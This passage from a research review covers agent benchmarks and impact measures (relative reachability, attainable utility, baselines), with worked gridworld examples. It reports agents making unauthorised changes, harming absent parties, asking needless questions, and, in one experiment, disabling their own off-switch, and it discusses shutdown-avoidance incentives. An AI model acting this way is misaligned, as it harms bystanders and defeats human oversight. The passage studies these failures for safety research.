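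Models asked before acting most reliably when the possible targets were unconnected. In ambiguous runs, they acted too soon 10.6% of the time with unconnected targets, 62.2% when the evidence was spread across email, calendar and support tickets, and 76.1% when the targets belonged to the same thread or series. Links may also make an extra change look helpful, which could explain why unauthorised changes overall were about twice as common among linked records. When a client complained by email and a related support ticket existed, four of the 11 models answered the email as asked and then added a comment to the ticket.

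It is not always clear which changes are authorised. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so reasonable users might welcome some of the changes labelled "unauthorised".

Stronger instructions reduce unauthorised changes, but agents also complete fewer tasks. On 115 of the harder tasks, researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. The share of runs with unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, and the share that reached the goal fell by 13–17 percentage points. Part of the drop in completed tasks is probably due to the test having no simulated user to answer questions. An agent that stopped to ask therefore failed the task, whereas a real user could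 have told it to go ahead.

Asking too many questions is also a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes least often of the 11 models (5.5% of runs), but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of the clear tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked them in only 2.6% of the clear tasks but made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of runs. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the individual figures are dated.

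Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can tell when to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, means that it should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%.

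On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind of task correctly and 59.1% of the second. They were no more cautious when a mistake would change something. On tasks where they should have stopped, they declined 63% of the time if the task involved an action and 62% if it involved only a report. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received that information, so failing to look was not the main problem.

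A model's skill at completing tasks did not predict whether it would stop when it should. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

Asking the user before acting may also fail to protect people who are absent from the conversation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that 43.7% of the favours agents completed for one another on trap tasks harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative existed every time. A user who requests a change may not know whom it will affect, so an agent that asks for approval should also name those people and any alternative that would spare them.

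## Impact measures: penalising unnecessary change

Asking for approval, protecting a list of goals and labelling tools as reversible or irreversible all require somebody to anticipate the harm. An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world or what a system can still achieve in it, whatever the change is. If a designer subtracts this score from the reward, the system has a reason to avoid changes that its goal does not require, including changes that nobody anticipated.

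### Low impact in place of a list

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the idea for very powerful systems. They pointed out that the goal of filtering spam from an email account is compatible with shutting down the internet. A designer can add exceptions to the goal, but has to add more and more of them as the system gains power. They proposed this objective instead:

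U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the impact score, and μ (mu) is the penalty weight. The task score has an upper limit that the system can easily approach, but the impact score has none, so no gain on the task can make up for an enormous impact. A limit like this would also stop a clinic from overriding a market's safety by rating its deliveries ever higher.

To measure R, the system compares its forecast of a world in which it was switched on with its forecast of a world in which it never was. The two worlds differ in countless trivial ways, such as the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination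 of values. The variables don't have to be important in themselves, because the hope is that a system could not take over the world's resources without disturbing at least some of them.

Because R compares probabilities, it leaves out effects the system could not have foreseen. Suppose a household AI gives a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and his changed mood decides a close election. The consequences are large, but the choice of breakfast made neither election result more likely in advance, so it counts as low impact.

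Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that they really wanted low *negative* impact but did not know how to define it. They also doubted that there is always a penalty weight that makes the system both useful and safe. People may report and discuss the mere fact that a powerful AI did something, so the system might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

One of their ways around this problem uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each AI calculates one of the two coordinates and assumes that the other AI is switched off. One coordinate alone can't deflect the asteroid, so each AI calculates that its own impact is low, but together they save the planet. By the same reasoning, several low-impact systems might together do great damage, a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein list among the known problems.

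The 2017 proposal was largely philosophical and gave no practical way to calculate R. Later researchers found a way to calculate it in small simulated worlds by measuring how an action changes what the system could do next.

### A small grid

An invented example illustrates three of the measures that followed. A robot has to get from the top left square of a grid to the top right square. A vase stands between them and breaks if the robot enters its square.

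| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower left** | **Lower middle** | **Lower right** |

The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase. The detour along the lower row takes four steps and leaves it intact. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken, so the grid has 11 possible states.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score an action by how much harder it makes it to reach other states. In a world without chance events, the *reachability* R(x; s) of state s from state x is γ to the power n, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to s and γ is a discount factor. If no sequence of steps leads from x to s, the reachability is 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all N states:

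d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, in this example the robot still waiting at the start. The "max" means only losses count. The system's total reward is its task reward minus λd, where λ is the penalty weight.

With γ at 1, a state counts as either reachable or unreachable, however many steps it takes to get there. From the start, the robot can reach all 11 states. After the direct route, it can no longer reach the five states in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. After the detour, it can still reach all 11, so the penalty is 0.

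If γ is slightly below 1, the measure also counts delays. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is still 0.45 for the direct route, but it rises to 0.005 for the detour because the robot is now further from the start. Counting delays matters when damage is slow to repair. If the robot could glue the vase back together in 50 steps, a measure with γ at 1 would assign no penalty for breaking it.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the system can return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because it gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so a robot that has already broken one vase could break a hundred more without adding to its penalty.

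### Attainable utility preservation

The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from the idea that a bad impact is a loss of our ability to achieve our goals. Making one paperclip hardly affects anyone's other goals, but turning the planet into paperclips would use up the matter and energy that almost every other goal requires. The essay then defines impact in general as any *change* in this ability, and uses the system's own ability as a stand-in for ours.

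Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the system a set of *auxiliary goals*, which it never has to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the system could expect on that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these scores, compared with doing nothing:

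penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The system's reward for the action is then

R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale, where scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the robot on the grid has three auxiliary goals, each worth 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps the robot still needs to reach that goal. The table shows these values after each possible first move.

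| Auxiliary goal | After waiting | After entering the vase's square | After moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at lower left | 0.990 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Stand at lower right | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Stand at lower middle with the vase intact | 0.980 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Total change compared with waiting | – | 1.000 | 0.030 |

The values after waiting add up to 2.94, so the scaled penalty is 0.34 for breaking the vase and 0.01 for moving down. The penalties total 0.35 over the whole direct route and 0.04 over the whole detour. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01 points, the robot takes the detour at any penalty weight between about 0.065 and 24, and stays where it is at higher weights.

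The robot was penalised for moving down, even though this improved its prospects for all three goals, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains deliberately. Suppose a system predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

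The discount factor γ also affects which route looks harmful. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the penalties on the grid are 0.51 for the direct route and 0.42 for the detour, because each value now depends heavily on where the robot is. Turner and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. Low values of γ penalised movement substantially, and about 0.996 worked best in the test they examined most closely.

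### The future-tasks reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, asked why side effects matter in the first place. Their answer was that people may later want the system to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it for a dinner party. They therefore reward the system for being able to complete possible future tasks:

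bonus = β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Vᵢ is the value the system could get from it, and β (beta) sets how much future tasks count relative to the present one. Each task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely. The system receives the full bonus when the present task ends and a small fraction of it at each earlier step.

A system with this bonus alone might take food away from a diner to keep future tasks involving the food possible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the first task. The system receives the reward for a future task only once both have completed it. In a world without chance events, Vᵢ therefore equals γ raised to the number of steps taken by the slower of the two.

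On the grid, with γ at 0.99 and β at 1, the bonus on reaching the goal is 0.97 after the detour and 0.53 after the direct route. A robot that had never moved would have scored 0.98. The shortfalls from that score exactly equal the relative reachability penalties of 0.005 and 0.45. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the two methods always create the same incentives in a world without chance events. The later paper therefore mainly justifies the earlier formula, and it replaces the vague problem of defining side effects with the more manageable one of choosing possible future tasks.

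### Tests in gridworlds

The first experiments used simulated grids only slightly larger than the invented one. In one test from the 2018 paper, a box blocks the robot's way. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes it to the right, where it can still move it. The robot can't restore the exact starting position after taking either route.

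Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 attempts, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scored them on a scale from 0 (the corner) to 1 (the safe route). Agents with no penalty scored 0, as did agents whose penalty depended only on whether they could return to the baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored close to 1.

These results show that a suitable penalty weight exists, but a designer could not have found it the same way. The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. That score already included the side effect, so a designer who knew enough to calculate it could simply have penalised the corner.

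Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids. In four, the agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, and in the fifth it earned 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In each, it also lost 2 points for a particular side effect, but it never observed this loss. In the test most relevant to bystanders, a person paced back and forth across the shortest path. An ordinary learning agent walked into the person, but agents with relative reachability or any version of the attainable-utility penalty avoided the collision.

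Those agents had no information about injury or pain. In the simulation, touching the person removes them from the grid, which makes every state that includes them unreachable. The agents avoided the person for the same reason they avoided wedging a crate in a corner.

The full attainable-utility method passed all five tests, relative reachability passed three, and the ordinary agent passed two. But Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so the comparison does not show that attainable utility is the better measure of impact. The full method also had a perfect model of each grid. A version that learned by trial and error passed four tests but disabled its own off-switch in the fifth.

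Each auxiliary goal in these experiments assigned a random value between 0 and 1 to every state. The standard setting used 30 such goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so protecting a few arbitrary goals often protects the one that matters. If random goals had nothing in common, a designer would need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

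Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks reward on grids, including a puzzle in which the robot must get past boxes to collect coins. The coins disappear when collected, so the robot cannot complete the task without some irreversible change. The table gives the average number of side effects per attempt.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
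| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility worked only when the robot could complete its task without doing anything irreversible. Collecting a coin was irreversible, so when the task required it, the robot lost the reward whatever else it did and had no reason to be careful with the boxes.

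This experiment also set the weight more realistically. The researchers chose the highest β at which the agent still completed its task or, in the neural-network version, still earned at least 90% of the full reward. A designer can do that without knowing what the side effects are.

The method's main limitation was computation. The exact version could not handle the three-coin puzzle, and the network that could left about a third of the side effects in place. *All's Well That Ends Well* aims to use less computation, with a penalty that is based on a measure of distance between states and whose size depends only on the system's final impact. This method was also tested in gridworlds.

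### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is impossible in a world with billions of states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

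The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the green cells, so the researchers used them to measure side effects. They compared the green cells at the end of each run with how they would have looked if the agent had never been there.

Random goals like those in the small grids would have been too hard to learn in SafeLife, so the agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to maximise that number. It spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from different situations, then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

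| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, a single, nearly arbitrary goal had this effect, and the penalty sometimes improved performance on the task. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But this does not explain why using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which they could not explain either.

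Some of the improvement may not carry over to other settings. The researchers adjusted the method only on the first task, where it removed the most side effects. In the main comparison, they tested agents in the same eight environments the agents had trained in, and the results varied with the choice of environments. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving.

A much simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its original state prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of the tasks. But agents with this penalty earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. An agent with the attainable-utility penalty could push a crate aside and put it back later with little loss, because the change was easy to undo.

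### Choosing a method without knowing who is nearby

When a system can choose between several routes or tools, these measures favour the plan that leaves the most options open. The robot on the grid takes the detour without any information about what a vase is or who owns it. In the earlier example of the agent that merged two files, emptying the source file made every state containing the old text unreachable, assuming there was no backup. Recording what had already been merged would have kept those states reachable.

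A designer can also choose auxiliary goals to suit the workplace. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate the equipment. On its next job, the robot would receive a penalty for anything that made these earlier tasks harder, such as spilling paint or damaging a machine. The designer would only have to teach the robot some tasks that an accident would disrupt, rather than list the possible accidents.

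However, all three measures are based only on the system's own options, so they can miss losses to other people, as with the tall robot and the high shelf. Penalties based on other people's welfare address this problem directly.

### A vase and a person on the same scale

Suppose a person instead of a vase is in the middle square, and the robot permanently injures them if it takes the direct route. The grid still has 11 states, five of which become unreachable, so the penalty is still 0.45. If the robot's description of the world records only its own position, both routes have a penalty of 0 when γ is 1, whether a vase or a person is in the way.

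Describing the vase in more detail can even make the penalty for breaking it larger than the penalty for injuring the person. Suppose the description records whether the person is injured, and whether the vase is broken or intact in one of nine places to which the robot could move it. Leaving aside the robot's position, this gives 2 × 10 = 20 states. Breaking the vase makes 18 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.9. Permanently injuring the person makes only 10 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5.

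Relative reachability also gives less weight to each additional victim. If each of several people can be either unhurt or permanently injured, injuring the first puts half of all combinations of these states out of reach, injuring the second another quarter, and injuring the third another eighth. The penalty for a fourth injury is therefore only one-eighth of the penalty for the first. Attainable utility preservation can avoid this pattern if the designer includes a separate auxiliary goal for each person, because each injury then adds the same amount to the penalty before scaling.

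Injuries that heal pose a different problem. With γ at 1, a broken arm that mends in six weeks carries no penalty, because the person's healthy state remains reachable. A lower γ would penalise the delay, but it would also penalise harmless movement, and those extra penalties can obscure a small risk of serious injury.

Suppose the direct route has a 1 in 50,000 chance of permanently injuring the person. With γ at 0.99, this risk adds about 0.00001 to the relative reachability penalty, while ending up in a different corner adds about 0.003. The robot would take two extra steps, at 0.01 points each, only if the penalty weight were above 2,000. But at that weight, the penalty for changing corners is more than 6 points and the goal is worth only 1, so the robot never leaves. With γ at 1, the same weight makes the robot go round the person, but it then has no reason to avoid breaking an arm that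 will heal.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more heavily than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That could put injuries above breakages, but the measure would then depend on information about what people value, which it was supposed to do without. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed that a measure without such information probably cannot be useful. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, nobody minds, but if it was special in some way, its owner has lost something. No measure can distinguish the two cases without information about which water people care about.

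She thought the information could come mainly from how the system represents the world. This representation should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing everything people care about, so it would include the colour of a vase but leave out the positions of its molecules. A household robot might learn suitable categories from its ordinary work.

Critics can reply that a designer who has to teach the system human preferences anyway might as well put them into its main objective. Krakovna was unsure about this, but thought a reward with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

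### Penalties on good changes

Some changes that benefit bystanders also reduce what a system can still do. A robot that clears a landmine from a field makes every state with a live mine in that field unreachable, so relative reachability penalises it. Attainable utility preservation also penalises changes that create new options. Krakovna and colleagues recognised that this could hold back desirable changes more than penalising losses alone would. But the penalty on gains is what discouraged the agents in the gridworlds from disabling their off-switches, so a designer who removes it would lose that effect.

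Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward rises with production, and its penalty rises with the total mass of waste. It therefore favours a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it discovered a free way to do so.

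To choose auxiliary goals that distinguish good changes from bad ones, the designer would have to capture what people value in every situation the system might meet. Lindner and colleagues point out that specifying this correctly was the original problem.

Lindner and colleagues also expect trouble as systems become better at forecasting. In a chaotic world, even walking across a room eventually alters the weather. A system that can trace such effects in detail may receive a large penalty for every action and so do nothing. If the designer lowers the weight of the penalty until the system acts, the penalty may no longer prevent it from causing a hurricane. They suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, so that a change cancels out if random disturbances would have caused it just as easily, but they knew of no working method that did this.

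The choice of baseline and the treatment of delayed effects are also unresolved. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless consider impact penalties a promising idea for safer AI. *Low impact agency* (2023) similarly considers the approach promising in the medium term, but finds low impact hard to implement and even to define. The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies to more pessimistic critics that nobody meant these penalties to be a complete solution.

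That reply is reasonable as long as designers keep their other safeguards. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna herself worried that a measure that seemed to work might give designers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out more useful protections. The evidence from games and grids is too narrow to justify dropping any safeguards. Work on these measures has since moved beyond games. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and adjusted its weight during use.

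Lindner and colleagues also propose that a high impact score should prompt the system to ask a person for advice, instead of automatically incurring a penalty. This would help with the measures' main weakness. The direct route's score of 0.45 shows that something is at stake but not whether it is a vase or a person, which someone looking at the square could tell at once.

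## What impact measures say about timing

An impact measure compares the result of an action with a *baseline*, a state of the world that counts as no impact. The choice of baseline mattered little on the small grid with the vase, where nothing changed unless the robot moved. In a market, where people come and go whatever the system does, the baseline determines whether the measure penalizes the system for changes it did not cause, for delayed harm, and for waiting.

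### Sushi and a vase on conveyor belts

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

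The baselines were tested on two simulated conveyor belts. On the first, a dish of sushi moves towards a diner, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and its trip takes the same time whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Knocking it off would be *interference*, which means lowering the measured impact by stopping a change that others or nature would have made.

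On the second belt, a vase moves towards the end, where it will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Putting it back afterwards would be *offsetting*, which means undoing an effect, even a wanted one, to reduce the measured impact.

| Baseline | Sushi in the baseline | What the agent does | Vase in the baseline | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Uneaten | Removes the sushi | Intact | Keeps the vase safe |
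| Inaction | Eaten | Leaves it alone | Broken | Puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Eaten | Leaves it alone | Intact | Keeps the vase safe |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent receives a penalty once the diner has eaten, because it can no longer reach states with sushi, as it could at the start. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. With either inaction baseline, the diner eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the difference is zero and the agent has no reason to interfere.

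The vase example shows the weakness of the inaction baseline. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Relative reachability counts only losses of reachability, and an agent with an intact vase can always break it. But breaking it takes a few steps, so if the discount factor γ is below 1, the broken states are slightly harder to reach than in the baseline. This small penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back, because it already has its 50 points and loses nothing by doing so. With γ at 1, the penalty disappears, unless the measure also counts gains.

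With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives any penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the same step as the reward. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes a safe vase and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The experiments matched this reasoning. Scores ran from 0 (the bad behaviour) to 1. On the sushi belt, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On the vase belt, discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, while the agent with no penalty scored 0.98. A badly chosen baseline can therefore be worse than no impact measure.

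The starting-state baseline is especially unsuitable for a system that should wait. Suppose a drone waits for a market to empty, and its description of the world includes the shoppers' locations. As they go home, the drone becomes less able to reach states with shoppers in the market, so its penalty grows the longer it waits, which would give it a reason to keep them there.

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues defined an incentive to interfere by considering an agent scored only on the impact term, with no reward for the task. The agent has this incentive if it can score higher than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They proved that comparing the agent with an idle reference agent removes the incentive in a world without chance events. In the sushi test, their neural-network version interfered 0.64 times per attempt without the reference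 agent and 0.05 times with it.

Chance events make the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor enters a room on 10% of days and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the visitor do so on those days and avoid knocking it over on the others. A baseline that averages over all days matches neither kind of day, so the agent would have to know what would have happened on that particular day if it had stayed idle. A simulation can replay the same random events with an idle agent, but nobody can replay the events on a real street.

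### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline can miss a delayed effect. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it three steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact and the agent could still remove it from the belt, so the agent has lost almost no options. At each later step, the agent does nothing, as in the baseline. The vase therefore breaks in both the actual outcome and the baseline, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

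The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given point on. The measure compares two rollouts, one starting just after the action and one starting from the world in which the agent skipped it. The vase breaks in the first but not in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be without rollouts. Suppose people will switch an agent off unless it disables its off-switch in one of the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 250 with their usual γ of 0.996. If it does nothing at the first step and disables the switch at the second, it can still collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step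 is therefore only 1 when compared with doing nothing for one step, but would be 250 when compared with being switched off. The version that learned by trial and error used no rollouts, so it disabled its off-switch.

A rollout must also run long enough to include delayed effects. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulated worlds at a single later step, so effects after that step would not count. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. Under their formula, a permanent loss that begins n steps after the action counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.99, a loss that begins after 100 steps counts for 37% of its full size, and one after 500 steps for less than 1%. An agent that can reach its goal by either bursting a pipe or starting a slow leak therefore has a reason to choose the leak, even if both would eventually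 flood the same cellar.

The simulated inaction can also make safe actions look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot can jump, but the simulation does not let it prepare to land. Similarly, a drone that takes off and then does nothing will crash, so the measure could penalise every take-off as a crash, even from a roof with nobody nearby. They suggest simulating what the agent plans to do instead.

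### Why an agent may leave the door open

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to undo its own delayed effects. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose the weighted penalty for the broken vase is 5 points and closing the door reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 points. These invented figures give the following losses.

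| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 5 | 5.1 |
| Inaction from the start | 5 | 0.1 |

The stepwise measure deducts the 5 points when the agent opens the door, because the simulated agent then does nothing and the vase breaks. Closing the door afterwards does not restore them. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so it keeps 0.1 points by walking away instead of closing the door. A measure that also counts gains might penalise it for saving the vase. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door stayed shut, which gives the agent a reason to shut the door.

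*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), an essay Krakovna published under her forum name, describes the same problem with a bystander. A car accelerates along a straight road and then keeps a constant speed unless it brakes. Ahead, the car's light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. When the car accelerates, it receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later stops. After that, driving on is the default, so running the light adds no penalty, while braking probably does.

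This is a serious gap for a system that has to choose when to act. A stepwise penalty can give the car a reason to delay setting off, but once the car is moving, the penalty gives it no reason to pause for someone who steps into the road.

In her 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said that she no longer considered the stepwise baseline a good idea. She preferred to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, a designer could reward the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back on the belt.

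Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent pursue the rewarded states despite their harmful side effects. Some tasks have no clear end state to reward. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, added that if an AI invents a cure for cancer, the benefits include everything the patients go on to do, and no designer can list all of that in a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem.

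*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise in which the agent plans several steps together and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then close the door, provided the period was long enough to include both leaving and closing. But it would have no incentive to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on. If a robot puts up a footbridge for a delivery, removing it an hour later is tidying up, but removing it a year later might cut people off from their homes.

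Later work has not settled on a replacement for the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, partly because this baseline guarantees no penalty for inaction. The 2026 method by Overman and Bayati also compares each action with a fixed baseline action. Tuning the penalty weight does not solve the problem, because no weight gives the car an incentive to brake.

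### When a penalised agent waits

With either inaction baseline, an agent that has not yet acted receives no penalty, so waiting sets it back only through discounting. The following derivation is original, not taken from the literature. Suppose an agent acts once, at step t. It earns a reward r and receives a penalty pₜ, which the penalty weight λ converts into points. Seen from step 0, acting at step t is worth

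γᵗ(r − λpₜ)

and never acting is worth 0.

If the penalty is the same at every step, the agent acts at once or never. When r is larger than λp, the net value of acting, r − λp, is positive, and each step of waiting shrinks it by a factor of γ. When r is smaller than λp, the net value is negative at every step. Raising the penalty weight λ can therefore stop the agent from acting but can never make it wait for a better moment.

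Waiting k steps is worthwhile only if the penalty falls fast enough to make up for the discounting:

γᵏ(r − λpₖ) > r − λp₀

Suppose the reward is 10, and the weighted penalty is 6 now, while a street is busy, but 1 after five steps, when the street is almost empty.

| Discount factor γ | Value of acting now | Value of acting after five steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.59 × 9 = 5.31 | Wait |
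| 0.8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.33 × 9 = 2.95 | Act now |

The agent waits if γ is above about 0.85. With γ at 0.8, it would act now even if waiting reduced the penalty to zero, because the delayed reward would be worth only 3.28, compared with 4 for acting now. If the penalty for acting now were 12 instead of 6, acting now would be worth −2, and the agent would wait even with γ at 0.8. Discounting therefore matters most when the harm is serious but smaller than the reward.

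The length of a time step also affects whether the agent waits. If each step is a minute and the street takes nine hours to empty, the agent waits only if γ is above about 0.9985. With a γ of 0.99 per minute, the drone in the first example would fly at noon.

The formula also discounts the penalty. This is hard to justify if the penalty represents an injury, because a broken arm hurts as much at 21:00 as at noon. If the designer discounts only the reward, waiting with γ at 0.9 is worth 5.90 − 1 = 4.90 instead of 5.31. The agent still waits, and if the penalty is constant over time, it still acts either at once or never.

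An impact measure has to account for who is on a street at each moment for its penalty to fall as the street empties. Otherwise the penalty is the same whether the street is busy or empty, and the system has no reason to wait.

Including the people or their belongings may not be enough, because relative reachability gives each additional loss half the weight of the one before. Suppose a delivery robot would wreck four parked bicycles if it crossed a square now, but only one if it waited five steps. The penalties are 15/16 and 1/2, so with a weight of 6.4 the robot loses 6 points now or 3.2 later. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.89 per step, crossing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.80, so the robot crosses now. If the penalty were proportional to the number of bicycles, and still 6 points for four, it would be 1.5 points for one. Waiting would then be worth 4.75, so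 the robot would wait and wreck three fewer bicycles.

An agent may also be able to lower its penalty without making anyone safer. Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) considers agents that restrict their own future choices to do this. Under attainable utility preservation, for example, if an agent first makes some of its own options unavailable, its later actions may change its scores on the auxiliary goals less. Armstrong attributes the problem to the measure's dependence on what the agent could do, not to the stepwise baseline starting afresh at each step, so choosing another baseline would not remove it.

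### Is doing nothing always free?

Critics can object that a measure that never penalises inaction lets a system stand by while people come to harm. Suppose the robot with a reward of 10 must close a leaking gas valve, and during the five-step wait the leak does the neighbours harm worth 1 point per step. With γ at 0.9, that harm adds up to 4.10 points and reduces the value of waiting from 5.31 to 1.22. Closing the valve at once has a value of 4, so the robot should do that. But the leak also continues in the baseline, so the impact measure doesn't count the neighbours' injuries and the robot waits.

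Krakovna and colleagues answer that the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. It filters out events that the agent did not cause. A default outcome may be terrible, but it is not a side effect of the agent's actions. In the discussion below her essay, Krakovna adds that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

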